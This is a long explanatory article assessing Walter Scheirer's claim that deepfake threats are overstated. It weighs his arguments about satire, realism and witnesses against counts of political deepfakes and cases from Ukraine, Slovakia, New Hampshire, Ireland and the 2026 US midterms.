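# Walter Scheirer's view that deepfake threats are overstated

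## Who Walter Scheirer is and what he claims about deepfakes

Walter Scheirer is a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. He works in media forensics, which develops methods for detecting altered images, videos and recordings. He says colleagues in the field have long warned that people will soon be unable to trust any visual evidence. Since 2021 he has argued in articles, interviews and a book that those who give such warnings overstate the threat from deepfakes.

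A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The first deepfakes appeared online in 2017. Early ones usually put one person's face onto another person in existing footage, or changed a speaker's face to fit different audio. Newer generators produce a whole clip from a written instruction, but some writers use "deepfake" only for the older swapping method, as in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an investigation of AI imagery on social media. In *The Strange History—and Even Stranger Future—of Digital Deception*, a short summary of his book, Scheirer uses the word only for video that AI has edited to change what a person is saying. The University of Rochester's *Are video deepfakes powerful enough to influence political discourse?* also includes still images and audio in its definition.

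Researchers also disagree about whether a deepfake has to deceive. Many of the definitions collected in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) include deception, but some do not, and a few even cover artificial heart recordings made to protect patients' privacy. The choice of definition affects any argument about how harmful deepfakes are, since someone who counts only deceptive clips will find mostly harm and miss the many face swaps made as jokes. The wider term "synthetic media" avoids the problem because it covers anything AI has generated or altered, whatever the purpose.

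A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI, by simple editing, a false caption or the reuse of old footage. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, a viral video appeared to show Joe Biden wearing a wire on the debate stage, but the "wire" was a crease in his shirt. In *Meme Warfare*, Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger (2021) used the case to argue that crude manipulation and false descriptions can have more influence than a sophisticated deepfake.

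### From hacker textfiles to media forensics

Scheirer encountered online fakery long before he studied it. In middle school, a friend showed him hacker "textfiles", homemade magazines that mixed video game cheats and instructions for getting into Unix computer systems with stories about UFOs and government conspiracies. He told Nautilus in *Stop Worrying About Deepfakes* (2023) that the stories couldn't possibly be true but made him want to keep reading. He soon began spending time in hacker chat channels, where people made things up partly for the pleasure of doing it well.

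Scheirer began university in international relations and came to computer science by accident, when he took a job in a research lab for extra money. After a doctorate focused on AI, a startup and a research post at Harvard, he joined Notre Dame in 2015. He holds senior positions in the field he criticizes. According to AI and Faith's *Walter J. Scheirer*, he chairs the IEEE Computer Society's technical community on pattern analysis and machine intelligence and sits on the board of the Computer Vision Foundation.

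DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, supported two projects in Scheirer's lab on spotting manipulated media. It also helped fund an "early warning system" for political disinformation, which the University of Notre Dame's *Early warning system being built to fight disinformation online* described in 2020. For that work, Scheirer, his colleague Tim Weninger and their team collected more than two million images and other items about Indonesia's 2019 general election from Twitter and Instagram. Violent protests after the result left eight people dead and hundreds injured. The team found both spontaneous and coordinated campaigns to influence the election and incite violence.

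Scheirer's comments in that announcement could have come from the people he now disagrees with. "The disinformation age is here," he said, and he asked readers to imagine a video or meme that put words into one world leader's mouth to set them against another. (A meme is an image, video or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on, often as a joke or comment.)

### His change of mind

Scheirer described his change of mind in the Notre Dame Institute for Social Concerns' *Fake or fiction?* (2024). His field had predicted that nobody would be able to trust visual evidence, and he said, "I sort of believed it in the beginning." But years went by, and he never saw a case of "a perfect fake image that leads to a crisis". By a perfect fake he means one realistic enough to pass as a true record of an event.

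His lab's findings online also influenced his view. Beasley reports in *Having Coffee With . . . Walter Scheirer* that many of the computer scientists on the detection projects treated anything manipulated as suspicious. Scheirer thought this did not fit the internet he knew, and most of the manipulated images his team found were innocuous. He called what they found "participatory fakery," meaning fake media made, mostly as memes, by ordinary people rather than professional propagandists.

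The timing of Scheirer's change of view is a little less clear. In ThinkND's *The New AI, Part 7*, a university podcast recorded on March 6, 2025, he said he had been very sceptical as early as 2015 and 2016, when "fake news" became a common phrase. Yet the warning about world leaders dates from 2020. These are consistent if he first doubted that online fakery was new and only later doubted the danger of deepfakes. *Meme Warfare* appeared in May 2021, so the later doubt probably arose within about a year of the warning.

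The Indonesian material may have pushed him in that direction. The University of Notre Dame's description of it lists doctored pictures, real news logos on invented stories, and provocative memes, but no deepfakes. He still treated coordinated campaigns as a problem. When his book came out, the university was still describing his research as an effort to combat those that incite violence and threaten elections.

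### The book

Scheirer wrote *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* during a 2020–21 fellowship at the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, in a group of scholars working on trust. The pandemic had just begun, and the old hackers he wanted to interview were at home with time to talk. Stanford University Press published the book in December 2023.

The book is a history told through case studies, from nineteenth-century darkroom tricks to large language models. It focuses on hackers, digital artists, media forensics specialists and AI researchers. In the first chapter, Scheirer sets out to judge fakes by their messages and not by "the integrity of the medium". He wants a practical way to separate fakes that add something to culture from those whose message makes them a threat.

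Scheirer starts from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who held that people live in two timelines at once, the physical world and a shared world of myth, and need both. He then borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a lie, which is an attempt to deceive someone for a specific, limited purpose, and bullshit, which is mostly empty talk by someone who does not care what is true. Scheirer says a myth is neither, because it has real content and binds a community together. He groups memes with myths because they are too creative to be lies, usually have no immediate goal, and carry too much information to be bullshit. He concludes that if a wish to tell meaningful stories explains most of the fake material online, the situation is "ultimately good".

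Much depends on that "if" and on the word "usually". Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that during the 2016 US election, Donald Trump's campaign made outrageous images that looked like everyone else's parody and satire but spread a more serious political message. This example is awkward for him because an image made to win votes has an immediate goal. If it also misleads, it meets Frankfurt's definition of a lie, even though it has the form of a meme. Scheirer acknowledges the difficulty in general terms in the first chapter, where he notes that creative work and malicious deception often rely on the same software.

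### Four claims

His view of deepfakes comes down to four claims. Any one of them could be false while the others are true.

1. Most fake media online is satire, art or storytelling. The internet is full of fake things, Scheirer told the Notre Dame Institute for Social Concerns in February 2024, "but most of it is creative fiction".
2. Deceptive deepfakes have not changed elections or set off political violence. People feared both from the start, he told Nautilus in December 2023, "but none of that has transpired".
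3. Realism is not what makes a fake influential. In the summary that accompanied the book's release in late 2023, Scheirer wrote that in disinformation "the perfect fake is neither prevalent nor effective".
4. The danger lies in the message, and an obvious fake can carry a dangerous one. The most effective propaganda is visibly fake, he told ThinkND in March 2025, "but the message is terrifying".

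Scheirer's claim about satire is about proportions, so testing it requires counting how many deepfakes are satirical. Even a correct count would not settle how much harm the rest do, because one successful deception can do harm no matter how many other deepfakes are jokes. His claim about elections and violence covers only events up to the day he made it, and a single clear counterexample from that period would overturn it.

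His claim about realism is broader, because his reason for it should also hold for future fakes. He takes that reason from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who doubted that even totalitarian governments could rewrite history plausibly. Scheirer argues that when many people have watched, recorded and talked about an event, it becomes nearly impossible to persuade them later that it went differently. He applies this to the 2022 deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, which too many people were in a position to contradict. The argument works well for public events but is weaker for private remarks, where the only witness may be the person who denies making them.

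Scheirer uses Soviet group photographs from which officials had been removed to show how an obvious fake can work. The censors left large gaps so that viewers would notice them and understand that the missing man had fallen out with the party and might well be dead, and that the same could happen to anyone who disobeyed. A seamless edit would have hidden the threat. Scheirer sees something similar in political memes, which do not need to look real to win over people who already sympathise with the message.

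### What he does not claim

Scheirer accepts that fakes can be hard to spot. In the book he calls the output of humans and machines "now indistinguishable", and describes this as arguably AI's greatest achievement so far. He told ThinkND that detection algorithms work but have "high error rates", and that he would combine them with other evidence, such as who first posted an image. Some fakes are still recognizable, and he has helped journalists expose several of them.

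Scheirer does acknowledge that the internet has dangers. "Myriad dangers lurk here," he writes on the first page of the book, and he supports state laws against deepfake pornography. In 2021 he and his co-authors treated the QAnon conspiracy movement and Russian election interference as real threats. They complained that social media companies relied mainly on analysing text to find harmful posts, and so missed pictures, videos and memes.

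According to the University of Notre Dame, Scheirer thinks a perfect fake is unlikely to fool the world, though he doesn't rule it out. None of the four claims is about fraud, such as a scam in which a cloned voice asks a relative for money. Evidence of such fraud would not refute him, but it would show that his argument covers only part of what people fear from deepfakes.

### When he said it

Most of Scheirer's public statements on the subject fall within a few months around the book's publication, before the US presidential election of 2024.

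- May 2021: *Meme Warfare* appears in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Scheirer and his co-authors write that deepfakes "haven't yet shaped major world events" and urge designers of detection systems to concentrate on popular fakes instead of perfect ones.
- December 2023: Stanford publishes the book, and Scheirer gives interviews to *IEEE Spectrum* and *Nautilus*.
- Early 2024: he is a guest on the BBC's *Deepfakes v democracy*, a discussion prompted by phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the state's primary.
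- February 2024: he describes his change of mind to the Institute for Social Concerns.
- March and April 2024: he comments for *USA Today* fact-checks of two fake pictures of Donald Trump, both listed in the University of Notre Dame's *Walter Scheirer*. In one of them he points to badly drawn hands and fingers as clear signs of AI.
- March 2025: on the ThinkND podcast he again calls the perfect fake a myth.

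The podcast is his latest known statement on deepfakes, and by December 2026 it was 21 months old. In it he also said that he found AI image and video generators interesting, but less disruptive than the companies selling them suggested.

Six months later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched Sora 2, a video generator with an app that lets anyone with a smartphone make a highly realistic deepfake from a line of text. WBUR (2025) reported that many of the clips that followed were jokes, such as a figure skater landing a triple axel with a cat on her head, but they also included a fake news interview about food stamps. According to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), Hany Farid, a professor who builds tools for detecting fakes, said in July 2026 that deepfakes had become good enough to evade those tools. Looking for badly drawn fingers no longer helps much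 either. If Scheirer is right that a fake's influence does not come from its realism, this improvement should have made little difference to politics.

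## Whether most synthetic media is satire, art or entertainment

Scheirer bases his first claim, that most fake media online is creative, partly on searches for such media. He once had his students search the internet for videos doctored with AI, and he told Nautilus that they brought back "memes all the way down." The magazine's own examples of such videos include a fake Tom Cruise talking about hand-washing and three US presidents playing the video game Call of Duty together.

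Neither Scheirer nor the magazine says how many students took part, where they looked, or how many videos they found. A search like this also favours jokes, because people share them and label them as fakes, while a deepfake that fools everyone will not turn up in a search for deepfakes. Students doing coursework are unlikely to have gone through pornography sites.

Scheirer told Beasley that most of the manipulated images his lab saw were parody or satire, often made for a particular group that could understand their layers of meaning. He calls this material participatory fakery. His account has the same gap, since he gives no total or percentages and does not explain how his team distinguished parody from deception.

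### The study of meme genres

The lab did publish one large study of memes with full numbers. *Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (Theisen, Brogan and colleagues, 2020) used the images the lab had collected around Indonesia's 2019 election, 174,328 from Twitter and 1,851,411 from Instagram. The images came from 26 hashtags and eight user accounts, which the researchers chose with help from CekFakta, an Indonesian fact-checking organization.

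The researchers wanted to sort memes into genres automatically, even when the images in a genre look quite different overall. Their software describes small patches of each image, links images with matching patches, and divides the linked images into groups. It can therefore match two pictures that both contain the same cartoon figure or hand gesture. It produced 7,691 groups. To check them, the researchers showed paid workers four images from one group and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The workers were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

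Undergraduates then sorted the groups under five labels: advertisement, dyed finger, tweet or text, political, and not related. No label covered satire or deception, so the study does not measure what share of the images were jokes. Many of the images were not fake. Nearly 10% were "dyed finger" images, in which Indonesians posted photos of their ink-stained fingers to show they had voted. Another 21.5% were advertisements, including many for a dubious supplement that promised to make adults taller.

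The political images included a cartoon mocking a gaffe by the candidate Prabowo Subianto, and photos of vote tallies that his supporters circulated as evidence of fraud. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had altered the tallies.

The study does support Scheirer on one point. Theisen and colleagues note that most memes are openly manipulated, so software that detects hidden edits is of little use on them. But they looked at one election, before AI image generators were common, and took their images from political sources that a fact-checker helped pick.

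### The argument from history

The rest of Scheirer's case is historical, and it begins with Greek pottery. Athenian workshops made vases by the hundreds of thousands, so ordinary households owned pictures of well-known myths. Painters played with these stories by swapping in stock characters. One vase in Scheirer's book shows a satyr as the hero Heracles, and another shows an owl dressed for war as the goddess Athena. He prints the owl beside a modern meme of a dog dressed as Darth Vader. Both change something familiar to make a joke or comment.

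In the late nineteenth century, photographers learned to expose a negative twice, so that a customer's portrait also contained a ghostly image of a dead relative. Scheirer sees today's deepfakes of the dead as a continuation of this "spirit photography". Newspapers also altered pictures. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* quotes an engraver who wrote in 1884 that all photographs were altered to some degree before they appeared in a newspaper, and an editor who wrote in 1898 that "everybody fakes".

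The hacker textfiles that Scheirer read as a boy brought the habit onto computer networks. Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that hackers also convinced the *Los Angeles Times* that they could move satellites in orbit, which was technically impossible.

Photoshop came next, and the fashion and advertising industries used it to change photos from the start. People feared it in the 1990s, and Scheirer thinks the same fear returns with each new technology and fades when the catastrophe doesn't come. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the older example of a 1912 bill in the US Congress, which failed in the Senate and would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

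This history shows that fakery is old and that people use every new medium to tell stories, but easy mass production may still make a difference. A spirit photograph needed a darkroom, a skilled photographer and a willing sitter, while a deepfake now needs only a line of text. Scheirer notes that with older media "you had to be an artist to tell the story", and he welcomes the change because more people can take part. But it also removes an obstacle for anyone who wants to deceive, so the mix of jokes and frauds in earlier periods is a poor guide to the mix today.

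### Myths, lies and bullshit

Scheirer thinks the mix is mostly good, based on Lévi-Strauss's idea of a "myth cycle", or shared world of myth. Lévi-Strauss thought a myth helps people by simplifying a contradiction that troubles them. Part of the relief comes from knowing that others use the same story. Scheirer believes the internet has revived this way of thinking after Western societies spent a few centuries trying to push it aside.

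Scheirer uses Frankfurt's definitions to separate these myths from lies and bullshit. The distinction is useful, but it is very hard to count images by category because you need to know why someone made each one, and you often can't tell from the image alone.

A myth can also be dangerous. Scheirer's examples of "madcap meme movements" include QAnon, and he accepts that some myths are meant to influence behaviour. So even if most fakes are myths, it doesn't follow that most are harmless. Some deepfakes also don't fit the scheme. A pornographic face swap that its maker openly calls fake is not a lie in Frankfurt's sense, empty talk, or the kind of shared story that Scheirer has in mind.

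### Satire that outsiders take literally

Scheirer thinks people overestimate how much deception there is because they misread jokes made for someone else. His main example is Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), a pamphlet suggesting that the poor of Ireland sell their children to the rich as food. Swift was attacking the neglect of the poor, as a careful reader quickly sees. Yet Scheirer says public readings still outrage people who take the pamphlet as a real call for cannibalism, which makes the joke funnier to those who get it.

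Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that hackers used the same technique. They wanted new members but were wary of outsiders, so they told stories that many newcomers would misunderstand. He thinks the same thing now happens on a much larger scale, partly because people scrolling through social media tend to notice only the surface meaning of a message. He says much of what people call misinformation is really parody, and "the out-group just hasn't figured it out."

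This is a good warning for anyone who counts fakes, since an outsider will probably classify some jokes as deceptions. But the Swift example is limited, because the proposal is so monstrous that an attentive reader can tell from the text alone that it isn't meant literally. A realistic clip of a politician saying something plausible may contain no such clue, so the viewer would need to know from another source that it is fake.

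A joke can also leave people with a false belief, whatever its author intended. Scheirer's book gives an example of a story that lost its original context. The Greek writer Herodotus described Persian ants, bigger than foxes, that dug up sand full of gold. Scheirer says Greek readers expected some myth in their histories, but hundreds of years later the Roman writer Pliny repeated the tale as fact.

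### What the counts show

The answer depends heavily on what counts as synthetic media. The broadest definition includes everything that has been altered. Scheirer writes in his book that the fake share of the internet is "currently unknown", and that nearly all the images and videos people share on social media have been altered in some way, if only by phone cameras that automatically make faces look better. By that definition, most synthetic media is probably routine touching up rather than satire or deception.

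Farid, the deepfake expert, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). His estimate doesn't distinguish jokes from frauds.

For deepfake videos alone, the early evidence goes strongly against Scheirer. By late 2019 researchers had found more than 14,000 deepfakes online. Most were pornographic, according to counts from that period, and Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future* puts the share at well over 90 percent. The great majority of the people shown were women, who usually had not consented. Scheirer's students also looked for AI-altered videos but got different results, most likely because they searched ordinary social media and not pornography sites.

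The early counts mostly left out clips from simple face-swapping phone apps, which most researchers did not class as deepfakes. Including them would probably have raised the share of jokes. The counts also predate generators such as Sora 2, which have added many joke videos, so the pornographic share may well be lower in 2026.

Political deepfakes are more evenly split between deceptive and non-deceptive uses. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They classed a case as deceptive if its maker seemed to want people to believe something false, such as that a candidate had said something they hadn't. They classed parody, openly AI-assisted campaigning and unintended chatbot errors as non-deceptive. Half of the cases, 39, were non-deceptive, or 39 of 74 if four financial scams are excluded.

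But many of the non-deceptive cases were not satire. In 19 of them, candidates or their supporters had used AI to improve campaign material. The other 20 included chatbot errors and AI newsreaders that protected Venezuelan journalists from their government, so satire made up at most about a quarter of the 78 cases. Some of the rest was image-making. In Indonesia, Prabowo, who was running again, used AI cartoons of himself to soften his reputation as a former general accused of human rights abuses.

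Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be incomplete. A list by the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. Journalists are also more likely to record a fake that alarms people than a joke about a candidate, so either list could understate the share of satire.

Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger collection, covering the 2024 US presidential election, for *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They gathered 414 candidate items from fact-checkers, news alerts for the word "deepfake", and an existing database of political deepfakes. They removed items that were no longer online, came from outside the main social media platforms, or fell outside May to December 2024. This left 231 deepfakes: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. Donald Trump appeared in 111 of them and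 Kamala Harris in 79.

The researchers categorized each item by content but do not report how many were satire. They warn that their sample is not random and probably overrepresents viral fakes and fakes of prominent candidates. Of the 231 items, 149 date from six days in August 2024, around the Democratic convention.

These data do show why counting items and counting views can give different results. Deepfakes from the week before the convention averaged about 23,000 likes, against about 61,000 for the rest. Views were even more uneven. Deepfakes posted on July 21, the day Joe Biden left the race, averaged 79.9 million views, while those posted outside the week before a major campaign event averaged about 1.5 million. One popular clip can therefore get more views than dozens of others combined, so whether that clip is a joke or a deception can determine which kind most people saw.

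Scheirer is probably right that most memes are satire, art or entertainment, although his evidence is mostly impressions. The counts of deepfakes don't support his view. Satire was a small minority of the early videos and at most a large minority of the election cases.

### Two hard cases from 2026

All of these counts depend on someone being able to tell satire from deception. A Republican campaign advertisement shows how difficult that can be. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a video by the party's Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to stand before the state flag and talk to the camera. Talarico never filmed it. The AI version of him recites social media posts that he wrote years earlier, and at one point adds "So true. So true." The words "AI-generated" appear in small type in a lower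 corner.

A spokesperson for the committee said that Democrats were panicking after "seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words". Talarico's campaign said his opponents were making deepfakes to mislead Texans. Both sides have a point, because Talarico did write the posts but did not perform them with a smile years later. Kapoor and Narayanan's test does not settle the matter, because it depends on whether the makers expected viewers to notice the label. The advertisement is clearly not satire, and its makers did not defend it as a joke. The Texas Republican Ken Paxton's campaign did use that defence for a video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat. The video carried a small note calling some of its AI content satire.

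*Generative Propaganda* (2025) sorts political uses of AI by whether they are obvious or hidden and whether they promote or attack someone. It found that political consultants and other creators usually keep their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. The Talarico advertisement is an attack that barely discloses its use of AI, so it doesn't fit well into a count whose only categories are satire and deception.

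Fake clips of late-night comedians are difficult because they look like satire. The first wave included crude AI videos of Jimmy Kimmel, which spread after ABC suspended his show in September 2025. LateNighter's *AI Clips of Jimmy Kimmel Are Spreading on Social Media* reported that they drew hundreds of thousands of views. NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* reported that such clips had become common by August 2026. One, in which a fake Kimmel talks about Trump's golf, had more than 230,000 views after three weeks on YouTube.

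Some viewers clearly believed the fake Kimmel clips, and one thanked him for speaking the truth. Jed Rosenzweig, LateNighter's editor, told NPR that the clips work because real Kimmel monologues about politics appear in people's feeds every day. A fake only has to look like another of these. Many of the fakes are not well made. Kimmel often disappears after about ten seconds, and the cloned voice continues over news footage.

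These clips deceive viewers about who is speaking, even though their content would be classified as comedy. A joke about Trump can be good satire even if the claim that Kimmel told it is false. The makers did not answer NPR's questions about their motives. Farid thinks some may have political motives and others may just want advertising money. If they are motivated by money, the clips are closer to Frankfurt's bullshit than to myth, because the makers need not care whether anything in them is true.

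They also reverse the pattern of misreading that Scheirer describes, in which Swift's admirers understood the joke and outsiders were fooled. Here, Kimmel's own viewers, who know his style and expect to see him in their feeds, are the most likely to be fooled.

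## Whether deceptive deepfakes have changed political events

A fake Jimmy Kimmel can fool his own fans without changing anything in politics. Scheirer's second and third claims are about whether deepfakes go further than that. Together they form an argument:

1. Realistic political deepfakes have been possible since 2017.
2. People predicted that deepfakes would upset elections and set off violence, and neither happened.
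3. Public events have many witnesses and leave many records, so a false version meets resistance however real it looks.
4. Those who warn of deepfakes have therefore overstated the threat.

The point about witnesses matters most, because a run of years without a disaster shows only that the warnings have been wrong so far.

The years when deepfakes had little political effect are also weaker evidence for Scheirer's view than they seem, because for most of the period he had in mind, few people could make a convincing one. In RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), the analyst Peter Carlyon notes that one popular fake of Tom Cruise took months of training, expensive graphics processors and a skilled actor to copy Cruise's mannerisms. Carlyon uses this to explain why propagandists stuck to simpler methods. Now that anyone with a phone can make a convincing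 deepfake, the elections since 2024 are a better test than earlier ones.

### What would count as an effect

A deepfake can fool a viewer, change their opinion, change their vote or change the outcome of an election, and each step is harder than the last. Someone may believe a clip but think no worse of the candidate, or think worse of the candidate but still vote for the candidate's party. A few thousand changed votes would change the result only in a close race.

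Scheirer's claim that deepfakes have not changed the course of an election is about outcomes. In the summary of his book, he also mentions "the failure of realistic Deepfake videos of public figures to influence viewer behavior". This broader claim would include individual votes, and it is much harder to defend because a deepfake can influence many viewers without changing the result.

### Arendt and the Zelensky video

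Scheirer's point about witnesses draws on Arendt's line "Conceptually, we may call the truth what we cannot change", in which he stresses the word "we". Arendt was less hopeful than his use of the line suggests. In the same 1967 essay, she warned that facts are fragile and that those in power can drive them out of the world, perhaps for good.

His main example is from March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers broke into the website of the television channel Ukraine 24, and a video appeared in which Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms and return to their families. The ticker on the channel's live broadcast carried the same false news of a surrender, according to The Conversation. The witnesses Scheirer means are the many people in the war with links to Zelensky's government.

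Arendt's point was slightly different, because she was writing about attempts to rewrite the past, which people remember. Ukrainian soldiers couldn't rely on memory to know whether Zelensky had surrendered, but they were in contact with people who could tell them. An army cut off from its commanders might have had more trouble finding out.

There are other good explanations for the failure. Ukraine had expected such an attack, and within minutes Zelensky recorded a real reply, which spread over a mostly stable internet connection. SWP's *Deepfakes*, from a German foreign policy institute, lists the quick reply, the connection and the video's poor quality among the reasons the fake failed, and warns that future conflicts won't always offer the same conditions. Roman Osadchuk, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, told Fortune (2022) that Ukrainians had ridiculed the picture and sound. This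 is a problem for Scheirer, who presents the video as a realistic deepfake that failed, because the failure of a fake that people ridiculed is weak evidence of what a good one would do.

Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, drew the opposite lesson from the same video. She and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas had been warning since 2018 of a "well-timed, destructive fake". In the University of Virginia's *With Zelenskyy Surrender Hoax, the Feared Future of Deepfakes Is Here*, she said their warnings were "coming to fruition". Scheirer is right about the outcome, since the army kept fighting. But someone had tried roughly what Citron predicted, and the attempt failed partly because the video was badly made.

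Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that people can trust each other's testimony partly because a recording might expose a lie. If deepfakes make recordings less useful as evidence, witnesses have less reason to be careful, and the testimony that Scheirer counts on becomes less reliable too.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, replies that this worry shrinks once one sees how much trust in recordings depends on social norms. On this view, better generators alone do not destroy that trust, because it never rested only on how hard recordings were to fake. Wilde (2025) argues similarly in *Pyrite or Panic*, accepting that deepfakes are becoming easier to make and harder to detect, but looking to better institutions instead of better software for protection. Both replies support Scheirer's view most in countries where people already trust some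 of their institutions.

### Whether crude fakes work better

After a year of headlines such as "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy", Yankoski and colleagues noted in a 2021 article that deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 presidential election. Their counterexample was the video of Biden's supposed wire.

The example shows that a deception that is very easy to make can spread widely. The article also says that such methods can be "far more effective and influential" than deepfakes, which is harder to show. If the test is whether a fake changed the outcome of the election, the wire video also failed, because Biden won.

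Simpler methods of deception are more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard* describes a collection of 941 false items about the 2024 US presidential election, of which only 6% involved AI. The most popular tactic, with 147 examples, was to assert something without evidence. Nearly 20% of the false claims exaggerated a candidate's popularity, for instance by misrepresenting crowd sizes. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, report that cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI content in this collection, and that in Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

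Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave an even lower figure for major elections around the world in 2024. AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that its fact-checking partners rated, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). Meta had an interest in a low number, and both counts leave out any fake that nobody recognized as AI. Neither count measures how much effect each fake had. Still, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the wider evidence from 2024 and concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI.

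Other sceptics have tried to explain why people who want to deceive make so little use of better tools. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024), Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos says many people have "a fairly naive idea" of how influence operations work, imagining that they change minds with convincing falsehoods. Miller says the people running real operations agree with what their targets already believe, flatter them, and then try to make use of that.

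Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument. They say AI makes misinformation cheaper to supply, but the demand comes from people who want support for views they already hold and don't insist on quality. They estimate that making any one of the 39 deceptive items in their study without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. They add that the argument may apply best to polarized countries with close races, where both sides already reach most voters.

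Carlyon found the same pattern in the early months of the Israel-Hamas war. One influential video used old footage of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un with false captions that made him seem to blame Biden for the war. Millions of people viewed an AI image of football fans in Madrid waving a giant Palestinian flag, although it looked like a video game. Carlyon thinks they liked what it stood for.

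Miller, Kapoor and Narayanan reach Scheirer's conclusion for a reason that doesn't fit well with his. Scheirer says a false version of a public event fails because too many people know it is false. The other three say people readily accept false versions that suit them, even crude ones. If so, witnesses offer less protection than Scheirer thinks, and realistic deepfakes have made little difference mainly because crude methods already worked. This explanation still supports his claim about realism, though it is much less reassuring than his.

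### Private conversations and late releases

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the vote. Since the supposed conversation was private, only those two could say from memory that it never happened, and both would have denied it even if it had.

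The timing made it worse, since Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours before a vote. Chesney and Citron had argued in their early work on deepfakes that a fake is most dangerous shortly before a decision that can't be reversed, such as an election, when it has time to spread but its victim doesn't have time to refute it. Scheirer's argument assumes that the truth will come out, but in an election it has to do so before people vote.

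Progressive Slovakia finished second, about five percentage points behind Robert Fico's party. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that offers deepfake-detection tools, cites Slovakia as a case where deepfakes influenced the outcome, according to Madrona's *Fakes, Deepfakes, and the search for True*. The party lost soon after the recording appeared, but that doesn't prove the recording influenced the result. Carlyon reports that people quickly exposed the recording as fake, and that those whose voices it imitated said it had not changed the course of the election. One monitoring group flagged 345,000 posts containing other disinformation about the vote.

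In a 2024 analysis of the case, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik also doubted that the recording deserved its reputation as the first deepfake to swing an election. They pointed to conditions that predated it, including low trust in institutions and politicians who spread disinformation themselves. The recording may have changed some votes, but to close a five-point gap, it would have had to reach and persuade a great many people within two days. The case is therefore not a clear counterexample to what Scheirer said three months later.

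The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, which also came just before a vote, reached about 20,000 residents, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt the calls had much effect, since the trick worked only on people who believed the president was personally phoning them to tell them not to vote. A voice impersonator could have made the same recording. The person responsible received a $6 million fine.

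Ireland had a similar case in October 2025. A few days before the presidential election, a video imitating a news bulletin from the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. It had nearly 30,000 views on Facebook before Meta removed it hours later. Connolly denounced it as fake and won with about 63% of first-preference votes. Scheirer would predict this outcome, because few political claims are easier to check than whether a candidate is still running. But with such a large lead, Connolly would probably have won even if many viewers had believed the video.

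In spring 2023, a fake photo of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly alarmed Wall Street, as Nautilus describes at the start of its interview with Scheirer. The picture showed no real person, so it was synthetic media rather than a deepfake in the strict sense. Still, it is a good test of the point about witnesses. Many people in the area could see that nothing had exploded, but some traders reacted before the correction reached them. The effect soon passed, so the photo did not cause the kind of crisis that Scheirer says he has never seen.

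False footage takes longer to expose during a war. False battle footage circulated during the 2026 Iran war, and viewers far from the fighting had few ways to check it. The witnesses to an air strike may be soldiers who cannot speak publicly or civilians without an internet connection. Such footage can mislead people abroad about who is winning, but commanders are less likely to act on it because they have their own reports.

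### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 were a much larger test. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, the Texas Democrat whom Republicans had shown reciting his old posts, won his Senate race despite being one of the year's most deepfaked candidates.

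Javaid (2026) concludes that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had yet to try many things. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that data AI companies gathered during these elections will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences.

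The result supports Scheirer, but less strongly than the headline suggests. The $187 million covers all AI-generated advertisements, including those that deceived nobody. Advertisements can also help a party that loses, because it might have lost by more without them. To measure the advertisements' effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

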